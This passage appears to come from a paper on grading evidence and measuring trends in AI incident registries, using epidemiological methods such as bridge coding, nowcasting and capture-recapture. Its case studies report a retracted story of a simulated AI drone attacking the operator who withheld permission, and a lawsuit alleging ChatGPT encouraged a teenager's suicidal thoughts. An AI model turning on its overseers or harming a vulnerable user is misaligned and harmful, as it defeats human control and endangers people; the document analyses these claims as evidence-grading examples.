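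Existing registry entries are less clear. An earlier copy of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 675* page, on the project's test site, stated as fact that the athletic director had used AI to make the clip, and listed only four reports, all about the arrest. The database has since added his criminal sentence to the description, but the title now reads "Allegedly Created". The wording is now more doubtful even though the evidence is stronger. Editors may have been reflecting the lack of an admission or applying newer rules on wording, but a reader can't tell which.

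The OECD monitor has at least two entries for the same event. One, OECD's *AI Deepfake Impersonation Leads to Lawsuit Against Baltimore County Schools* (2025), covers a lawsuit that Eiswert filed. The other, OECD's *Baltimore Official Sentenced for AI Deepfake Framing of School Principal* (2025), has a machine-written summary that mentions "fake audio and video recordings" and a guilty plea. The fake was audio only, according to BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community*. The summary also leaves out that Darien did not admit guilt. If the record had a field for the criterion met, someone would have had to look up the plea.

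The case also shows how a low grade could hurt a victim. When The Banner published the union's explanation, many readers took it as an excuse, the BBC found. A registry that labelled the AI claim "suspected" might have reinforced that belief. But no evidence supported a higher grade at the time, and the next person to blame AI might be lying. A registry could better address this by printing the reason next to the grade, such as "no independent expert has examined the clip yet". The separate grade for the event would also have shown that the harm to Eiswert was well supported, whoever had made the clip.

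Updating a record promptly may matter even more. Eiswert alleged in a lawsuit, since settled, that the school system had refused to correct the record. Months after the arrest, the BBC's reporter met a resident who talked for several minutes as though the clip were real, until her husband reminded her that it was fake.

### The drone that attacked its operator

At a conference in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone attacked its human operator. In his account, the drone was supposed to destroy missile sites but needed the operator's permission, and the operator's refusals prevented it from doing so. The War Zone reported the story from the conference organiser's summary and noted that it was unclear when the test had taken place or what kind of simulation it was.

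The story was widely shared before the Air Force denied it on the evening of 1 June. The next day, the organiser said Hamilton had retracted the story and had been describing a "thought experiment", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI in conflict*.

| Date | New evidence | The test occurred | Contested |
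|---|---|---|---|
| Late May 2023 | A senior official describes the test | Suspected | No |
| 1 June | The Air Force denies it | Suspected | Yes, by the Air Force |
| 2 June | The official withdraws the account | Discarded | No |

Even the strongest version of the claim described a simulation that harmed nobody, so some registries would have treated it as a hazard. The grades work the same way for hazards and incidents. Once an editor discards the event, the questions about the AI's role no longer apply.

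The denial alone was not enough to discard the claim, because the Air Force had an obvious interest in the answer. The retraction was enough because Hamilton was the only source. But a retraction does not prove that nothing happened, especially when it comes from an employee of the organisation that issued the denial. Full Fact made the same distinction in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*. It could not verify every simulation that the Air Force might have run, but it found no evidence that the incident had occurred as described. The record should therefore give "only source withdrew" as the reason for discarding the claim, and an editor could reopen it if documents about a real test emerged.

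Deleting the record would be a mistake, because the story kept circulating after the retraction. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed*, checked an Instagram video that presented the story as true on 2 June, after the Air Force had denied it. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* still opens with the original claim, although its editors added the clarification. Someone who finds such an article and searches a registry should find a record marked as discarded, which is more informative than no record. Keeping the record would also make registry editors less likely to add the story again by mistake.

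### A lawsuit over a suicide

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In November, OpenAI filed an answer denying that ChatGPT caused his death. It argued that he had misused the product, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that the complaint quoted his conversations selectively.

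By the end of that month, the first two claims met the criteria for confirmed, because nobody disputed the death and OpenAI's defence relied on his conversations with ChatGPT. The AI's contribution to the death was suspected and contested. No independent expert had publicly assessed the full conversations, and experts paid by either side would not count as independent.

The table shows how different events could change the grade for contribution.

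| Event | Grade for contribution |
|---|---|
| An independent expert sees the full logs and concludes that ChatGPT probably contributed | Probable |
| A court finds that ChatGPT contributed | Confirmed |
| The parties settle without an admission | Suspected |
| A judge dismisses the case on a legal point unrelated to the cause | Suspected |
| A jury decides that the parents have not proved their case | Suspected, with the verdict noted |
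| An investigation finds that something else fully explains the death | Discarded |

The claim about contribution would stay "suspected" even if OpenAI won at trial, because a jury that finds too little proof of a cause has not found that the cause was absent. OpenAI might reasonably object, but the history would show the verdict, and analysts could leave out such cases. Even if an editor discarded the claim, the record would remain, because the death and the conversations would still be confirmed.

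"Confirmed" can also sound more certain than it is, because both civil and criminal court findings meet the criterion. In a US civil case, a plaintiff usually needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Recording the kind of finding would let readers treat the two differently.

### Disagreement between graders

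Agarwal and Nene warn that people classify AI incidents differently depending on their experience and understanding. Criteria based on documents should reduce this variation, but editors will still disagree about whether an expert is independent or whether two sources have separate knowledge.

Giving each record three grades also gives editors more chances to disagree. Suppose two editors each choose the right grade for a claim 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that both get all three grades right is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A registry should therefore measure agreement separately for each claim. Two editors could grade the same 100 incidents without seeing each other's answers, and the registry could publish the results. If the editors often disagreed about whether a contribution was suspected or probable, the registry should merge those two grades.

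### The work involved

Small teams would struggle to grade everything. When Agarwal and Nene examined the AI Incident Database in May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of its 657 incidents. The database has since grown to around 1,600. If grading took 20 minutes per incident, which is only a guess, the backlog would take about 530 hours, or 13 weeks of full-time work.

Editors could start with new incidents, whose sources they have to read anyway, and mark older ones "not graded". They should not make "suspected" the default, because readers then couldn't tell a weak case from one that nobody had assessed. A language model could search old records for court rulings and admissions, and a person would check any record before it was marked confirmed or discarded.

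Court cases can last for years, so a "last checked" date would help readers recognise an outdated grade. Editors could review contested incidents once or twice a year and leave the rest until someone submits new evidence. Companies and victims have an incentive to submit it, although each will mostly send evidence that helps their own side.

### Legal risk

Publishing an allegation about a named person or company can lead to a defamation claim. In many countries, a publisher can be liable for repeating someone else's false accusation, though US states generally protect fair and accurate accounts of court proceedings. A registry that already publishes allegations faces this risk whether or not it grades the evidence.

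Grades could lower or raise the risk. Citing a document for each claim makes it easier to show that an editor described the evidence accurately, but a mistaken "confirmed" is more damaging than a mistaken "allegedly". Editors should therefore word each grade as a statement about the evidence, such as "a court found that the system contributed", and avoid implying more guilt than the document establishes. In the Pikesville case, that means recording a conviction for disturbing school operations, not for using AI. A registry that expects to name people should have a lawyer review its standard wording in the countries where it operates.

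A registry also needs a way for people to challenge a record. The 2022 CVE policy gave organisations three business days to acknowledge a dispute and normally five more to decide it, after which the losing side could appeal. A small registry would need longer deadlines but could follow the same steps.

Discarded records need the most care because they can keep a false accusation in public view. Editors could remove the names of people the evidence has cleared but keep the date, type of system, grades and reason for discarding the claim, so that researchers can still measure the registry's error rate.

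## How to measure trends when grades and definitions change

Grades let a registry count incidents by the strength of the evidence, but those counts can still rise or fall when the number of real incidents stays the same. Editors may start to accept weaker evidence, fall behind on checking recent events or make more mistakes. The public may pay more attention to AI or use it more. Epidemiologists have ways to correct for all of these distortions, although some need information that AI registries do not keep.

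### Accepting weaker evidence

Suppose a registry has 80 confirmed incidents in each of two years. In the second year, its editors also begin to accept suspected incidents and add 120 of them. The published total rises by 150%, from 80 to 200, even if AI did no more harm than before. (These numbers are made up, as are those for the other unnamed registries.)

Counting each suspected incident as a fraction of a real one corrects for the false reports that the new rule let in, but not for the real events that the old rule excluded in the first year. If about a quarter of suspected incidents turn out to be real, the second year's total becomes 80 + 0.25 × 120 = 110, which is still 37.5% higher than the first year's.

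| Method | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Published total | 80 | 200 | +150% |
| Suspected incidents weighted at 25% | 80 | 110 | +37.5% |
| Confirmed incidents only | 80 | 80 | 0% |
| New rule in both years, if year one also had 120 suspected incidents | 200 | 200 | 0% |

Counting only confirmed incidents gives a consistent series, provided editors put as much effort into seeking confirmation as they did before. But it leaves out the early warnings that were the reason for accepting weaker evidence.

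Double coding keeps trends comparable when a rule changes. Editors classify the same reports under both the old rule and the new one, so any difference must come from the rule. Statisticians who count causes of death call this bridge coding. They code a large set of death certificates twice and calculate the ratio of the two counts for each cause, according to *Cause-specific mortality time series analysis*. The method also works when the rule stays the same but the coder changes. *COVID-19 as cause of death*, a Dutch bridge coding study, lists the switch from manual to automated coding among the method's uses, so a registry could double code reports when a language model takes over from human editors.

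The choice of which year to code under both rules can affect the measured trend. Year two is easy to code this way because the registry already holds everything that either rule would accept. Suppose the new rule gives 200 incidents for that year and the old one 80, a ratio of 2.5. Multiplying year one's 80 incidents by 2.5 gives 200, the same as in year two. But this assumes that suspected incidents were as common relative to confirmed ones in year one as in year two. If there were only 60 suspected incidents in year one, the count under the new rule rose from 140 to 200, a 43% increase that the ratio would hide.

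To measure a trend after a registry widens its rule, editors have to apply the new rule to year one, which is possible only if they kept the reports they rejected. Even a full file of rejections may be incomplete as a record of year one, since people who knew that the registry turned away thinly sourced stories may not have sent them. A registry that plans to widen its rule would do better to collect the weaker reports for a year before it starts to publish them.

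Editors who lack time to double code every report can double code a random sample, but they should not skip the reports that are hard to code. *A Novel Time Series Approach to Bridge Coding Changes* notes that Canada and Italy both left some records, probably the hardest to code, out of their bridge coding, which could have altered the ratios. A registry also cannot safely use another registry's ratio. In mortality statistics, the ratios differ between countries, partly because doctors and coders have different habits.

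Most European countries had apparently never double coded deaths for a change in the international classification of diseases when *Cause-specific mortality time series analysis* appeared. Without double coding, an analyst can try to estimate the effect of a new rule from the jump in the series itself. For Canada and Italy, this method gave ratios in the same direction as double coding but of a different size. The method would be riskier for AI incidents, because a popular new product could launch in the month the rule changed and cause its own jump. The re-estimate of China's early COVID-19 cases had the same weakness, since testing expanded as the definition widened.

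### Waiting for confirmation

Suppose that 100 incidents happen every month and the rule never changes. Editors confirm 20% of them at once and a total of 60% within a year. A chart of confirmed incidents by event date will show 60 for the same month last year and 20 for this month, so a steady number of incidents will look like a fall of two-thirds.

Epidemiologists correct for this with a reporting triangle, a table with a row for each period in which events happened and a column for each length of delay. It is called a triangle because the cells for recent events and long delays are still empty. The table below shows the made-up registry at the end of January 2026. Each cell gives the number of incidents that editors had confirmed within that delay.

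| Event month | At once | After 4 months | After 8 months | After 12 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| January 2025 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| May 2025 | 20 | 40 | 50 | |
| September 2025 | 20 | 40 | | |
| January 2026 | 20 | | | |

An ordinary chart would plot the last number in each row, which gives 60, 50, 40 and 20. Each column compares months at the same age, and none shows a fall.

The table can also be used to correct recent counts for late confirmations. In *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) divide the cases reported so far by the share they expect to have arrived by now. If four cases have arrived, and 40% have usually arrived by this point, they expect a final count of 4 ÷ 0.40 = 10. In the made-up registry, a third of the first year's confirmations arrive at once (20 of 60), so the estimate for January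 2026 is 20 ÷ ⅓ = 60. This estimate includes only the incidents that editors will probably confirm within a year, not all 100.

Only one row of the table is complete, and a share based on one month would be unreliable. The method therefore calculates growth from each column to the next, using every row that has both numbers. Confirmed incidents double in the first four months (based on three rows), grow by a quarter in the next four (two rows) and by a fifth in the last four (one row). The estimate is again 20 × 2 × 1.25 × 1.2 = 60. When Johnson and colleagues tried the method on German COVID-19 hospital admissions, ignoring the incomplete rows made the estimates slightly worse overall.

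They measure uncertainty by making estimates as of earlier dates, using only the data available then, and comparing them with the eventual figures. In the German data, their 95% intervals contained the eventual figure 96% of the time. According to *Nowcast-It*, insurers originally devised this kind of correction for claims that had not yet come in, and researchers later applied it to HIV and AIDS data.

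The correction's main assumption is that delays stay the same, but they often change. *A modelling approach for correcting reporting delays in disease surveillance data* notes that delays may shorten in a busy season because doctors are alert, or lengthen because the health system is overloaded. Suppose the registry hires another editor and can confirm 30 incidents immediately instead of 20, while the number confirmed within a year stays at 60. Until the table reflects the shorter delays, the correction will give 30 ÷ ⅓ = 90, a false rise of 50%.

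Different kinds of incident also need their own tables of reporting delays. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the delay between events and reports in the AI Incident Database. The average for self-driving vehicles was 170 days, while the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. A few very long delays pull up the average for vehicles, but their fitted model still implies a median of about 17 days. Johnson and colleagues found that German hospitals reported young children faster than other patients, and that applying the national pattern of delays to children under five more than doubled the error score.

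An editor can withdraw a confirmation, which is a complication that most disease data lack. Each cell should therefore count the incidents graded "confirmed" at that age, not all those that had ever been confirmed. A registry can fill in such a table only if it keeps the date of every grade change.

### When the error rate changes

A registry's mistakes can also change from year to year. The effect follows from the definitions of positive predictive value and sensitivity. If R is the number of recorded events and PPV is the share of them that are real, the registry holds R × PPV real events. If T is the true number of events and Se is the sensitivity, it also holds T × Se real events. The two must be equal, so

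T = R × PPV ÷ Se

The made-up years below show how a change in predictive value or sensitivity can imitate a trend or hide one.

| | True events | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Recorded events |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting year | 120 | 50% | 75% | 80 |
| Editors search better | 120 | 75% | 75% | 120 |
| More false reports get in | 120 | 50% | 50% | 120 |
| Events double, but editors find half as large a share | 240 | 25% | 75% | 80 |

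Medical studies often use specificity, the share of non-events that a system correctly leaves out, in place of predictive value. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies Affects Estimation*, for example, bases its correction on specificity. Specificity is impractical for AI incidents because nobody can count the non-events, such as every chatbot conversation in which nothing went wrong.

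Auditing a random sample of a registry's records gives an estimate of its predictive value, the share of records that describe real events. Kegler (2005), in *Reporting incidence from a surveillance system with an operational case definition*, worked out the method for CDC's count of brain injuries, which relied on diagnosis codes in hospital records. Reviewers read the full medical records for some of the cases to see which were real. If a registry has 500 records and auditors find that 40 of a random 50 are real, its predictive value is about 80% and it holds about 400 real events.

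The adjusted count is less certain than it looks, because a different 50 records might have given 36 or 43. Kegler showed that the variance of the adjusted count is approximately

T′ × [1 + (1 − PPV) × (1 − f) ÷ f]

where T′ is the adjusted count and f is the share of records audited. Here that is 400 × (1 + 0.2 × 9) = 1,120, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 334 to 466. An analyst who treated 400 as an ordinary count would get 361 to 439. In Kegler's simulations with the same proportions, intervals of this narrower kind contained the right answer only 77% of the time.

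Auditors of an AI registry would often be unable to tell whether an incident was real. If they audit 50 incidents and find that 30 are real, 10 are false and 10 are impossible to settle, the predictive value in the sample is between 60% and 80%. Dropping the 10 unsettled incidents would give 75% and hide that uncertainty.

Auditors should also sample each grade and each kind of incident separately. In *Misclassification bias in chronic disease case ascertainment algorithms*, Hamm, Marrie and colleagues (2026) used one approach to find two diseases in health records from Manitoba, Canada. Across versions, its predictive value was 92–95% for diabetes in young people but only 21–60% for multiple sclerosis, which was much rarer in their data. They also warn that a correction from one group of patients may not apply to the general population. Similarly, an audit of robotaxi crashes would reveal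 little about the error rate for deepfake incidents.

No audit of this kind can estimate sensitivity, because every record that auditors check is already in the registry. Kegler pointed out that estimating sensitivity might require reading a very large sample of general medical records to find enough cases of a rare condition. Auditors of an AI registry could read a sample of rejected reports to find events that editors wrongly turned away, but they would still miss events that nobody submitted.

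Sensitivity can also shift without anyone noticing. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps that a harm must pass to appear in a public database. Someone has to detect it, recognise the role of AI, make a record, and get that record to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its rules. If 80% of the harms that reach each step pass it, 26% pass all six. If 85% pass each step, 38% pass all six, and the registry gains 44% more records from the same harms.

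### Attention and use

Even an accurate count of harms can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because people may be using it more. The number of records is the product of three things:

records = amount of use × real harms per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose that use of AI triples, harm per use halves, and the share of harms recorded doubles. Leaving out false records, the registry then has three times as many records, although total harm has risen by 50% and each use is half as risky.

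Dividing the number of incidents by a measure of use, such as miles or conversations, removes the first factor. Abraham and colleagues did this for self-driving vehicles, using the mileage that companies must report to California. They found 39 incidents in the AI Incident Database over a period in which the vehicles drove 23.4 million autonomous miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly count was flat and the rate drifted downwards, so they concluded that wider deployment, not growing risk, accounts for the number of incidents. But the fall in the rate was small enough to be chance (p = 0.274), and some of the incidents happened outside California, which the mileage doesn't cover. It is safer to conclude only that the data show no sign of rising risk.

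Dividing incident counts by a denominator does not correct for changes in news attention. In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in California's mandatory reports dropped to almost zero, but the average number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, though the rise was within the range of chance. An analyst who had only the news-based count could not have told from it that a large fleet had stopped operating.

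More generally, the monthly counts from the two sources were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, and allowing for late news coverage raised the correlation to no more than 0.20. This is partly because companies must report minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. The database also had between zero and four incidents a month, too few for a close match.

Analysts sometimes use the volume of news or web searches to correct for attention. In their study of deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues adjusted for Google searches and the popularity of deepfake software. The count of incidents surged in 2023, but after adjustment the turning point was March 2022. That date depends on how well searches track attention and how well software popularity tracks use, and the estimated effect of searches was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

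News volume is an imperfect control for two reasons. First, harm causes news, so if reports about AI double because AI is doing twice as much damage, dividing by the number of reports removes a real increase. Second, coverage per event can change. Kolomiiets (2026), in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*, a dataset of aviation accidents, cites research showing that news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 even as such accidents became less frequent. Coverage per AI incident could instead fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) expects growing attention to raise the number of reports and each incident to get less coverage as AI becomes routine, but nobody knows which effect is larger.

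A registry's count also depends on the effort put into reporting. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions. If a few of the most active contributors stopped, the count could fall noticeably. A registry could guard against this by searching a fixed list of news outlets with the same terms every month and publishing the results as a separate series. That series would miss many incidents, but its sensitivity should be steadier.

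### Using two registries to check coverage

If two registries cover the same kind of event, researchers can use the overlap between them to estimate how many events both missed. Biologists first used this method to count fish and other animals. According to *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, epidemiologists adopted it largely because they do not know how sensitive their surveillance systems are.

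Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022), in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, tested it on deaths from work injuries in Norway between 2000 and 2003. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths and the national register of causes of death had recorded 141, of which 98 were the same people. The inspectorate had therefore found 98 of the other register's 141 deaths, or about 70%. If it found the same share of all deaths, the total is 171 ÷ (98/141), or 246. In general,

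N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

where N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers in the two registers, and m is the number in both. If m is small, researchers often use a variant called Chapman's formula, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1, as *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* does. Dividing the number of recorded cases by the estimated total then gives the share that the system covers.

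Gjertsen and colleagues checked their estimate by linking four national registers, which together contained the same number of deaths, 246. Some deaths may be missing from all four registers, and pairing the inspectorate with the public compensation register gave an estimate of 265, so the match is a little less impressive than it looks. It is still strong evidence that the method can work when registers are reasonably independent, meaning that a death in one is no more likely than any other death to be in the second.

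AI registries usually don't meet that condition because they all record the widely reported incidents. In the made-up example below, each of two registries records 80% of those incidents and 5% of the rest.

| | Widely reported | Barely reported | All incidents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True number | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| In registry A | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| In registry B | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| In both | 64 | 1 | 65 |
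| Estimate from the overlap | 100 | 400 | 154 |

The overlap formula is right for each kind of incident separately, but it gives 154 instead of 500 when applied to all of them together. Registry A seems to have found 65% of all incidents because most of the incidents in B are widely covered ones that A also found. Splitting incidents by how much coverage they received would fix this in theory, but the estimate of 400 for the less covered incidents depends on a single incident that both registries recorded. If they had shared two, the estimate would have been 200.

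*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same bias in health data and recommends using at least three sources, so that researchers can test whether any two depend on each other. A third AI registry may not help much. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) combined the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC to study harm to children, and notes that all three rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting. They could all miss the same harms, especially slow ones such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which rarely produce a single event to report. Allmendinger and colleagues note that such databases also over-represent large, English-speaking companies. One estimate of coverage would therefore not suit every company.

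Estimating the overlap between two lists is pointless when one contains the other. Kolomiiets decided against an overlap estimate for aviation accidents because the two global lists suitable for comparison were already among the corpus's sources. The same problem would arise in comparing the MIT tracker with the AI Incident Database, its only source of incidents.

Matching is another source of error. If analysts fail to recognise that two entries describe the same event, m is too small and the estimate too high. False records also inflate the estimate, because an event that never happened will seldom appear in both registries. Kolomiiets checked a random 60 of the 3,441 merges made by the matching software and found no mistakes, which is still consistent with an error rate of up to 6%. Analysts would have to remove the OECD monitor's many duplicates and general stories before trying to match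 its entries.

A second source that does not depend on the news would be far more useful. Analysts could check what share of the injury crashes that companies had to report to regulators also appear in the AI Incident Database. That share would measure the database's sensitivity fairly directly, though only for that kind of crash.

Overlap between news-based registries can still reveal a change in coverage. Suppose registry A contains half of registry B's incidents from 2025 and 70% of those from 2026. If A's coverage really improved that much, it would have 40% more records for 2026 than for 2025 even if the number of incidents stayed the same. Analysts can also use two such registries to estimate the total number of incidents, and that estimate has some value as a minimum once they have removed duplicates and doubtful records.

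### Publishing a trend

We propose that a registry publish a separate series for each grade and keep a frozen copy of every annual release beside the current data. The numbers below, again made up, show why both are necessary.

| Grade | 2025 incidents, as published in January 2026 | 2025 incidents, as they stand in January 2027 | 2026 incidents, as published in January 2027 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
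| Confirmed | 40 | 66 | 44 |
| Probable | 30 | 34 | 36 |
| Suspected | 80 | 50 | 100 |
| Discarded | 5 | 20 | 10 |

In the current data alone, confirmed incidents appear to fall by a third, from 66 to 44. With the frozen copy, we can compare the two years at the same age, and the count rises by 10%, from 40 to 44. If confirmations arrive at the same pace as last year, the 2026 total will reach about 73 (44 × 66 ÷ 40).

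Readers usually cannot rebuild an old release from live data. Kolomiiets's aviation corpus keeps only the latest version of each source record, so when an investigator revises a death toll, the new figure replaces the old one. Kolomiiets published a frozen snapshot with a permanent identifier alongside the live data so that others can reproduce the published figures. An AI registry could do the same each January with little effort.

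A chart should mark every break in the series, including changes to the definition, the search terms, the list of sources and the version of any language model that sorts reports. The line should stop at each break and start again, and the registry should show counts under both the old and new rules for an overlapping period.

Finally, the registry should give a range instead of one total. The simplest range for 2026 runs from 44 incidents, if only the confirmed ones are real, to 180, if every incident that editors have not discarded is real. This range is too wide to be much use by itself, and it leaves out incidents that the registry missed. An audit of each grade would narrow it. If auditors found that 95% of confirmed incidents, 80% of probable ones, and between 20% and 40% of suspected ones were real, the registry would hold about 91 to 111 real incidents.

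Correcting for missed events widens the range again, sometimes by a lot. *Comparison and bias analysis of medically attended acute gastroenteritis incidence estimates* corrected an estimate of how often members of a US health plan sought care for stomach illness, and got 4.3 episodes per 100 people a year. The correction assumed a specificity of 97.4%. Lowering that by one percentage point reduced the estimate to 1.4, and raising it by one point increased the estimate to 7.1. Reporting a single corrected figure would have wrongly suggested that it was more reliable than the uncorrected one.

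Trends need the same care. Suppose a registry has 80 records one year and 120 the next. Its predictive value was 75% in the first year and between 60% and 70% in the second, while its sensitivity rose from between 40% and 50% to between 50% and 60%. The formula then gives 120 to 150 true events in the first year and 120 to 168 in the second, so the real change could be anywhere from a 20% fall to a 40% rise. The registry should publish that range and state that the data don't show whether incidents increased, even though the number of records rose by 50%.
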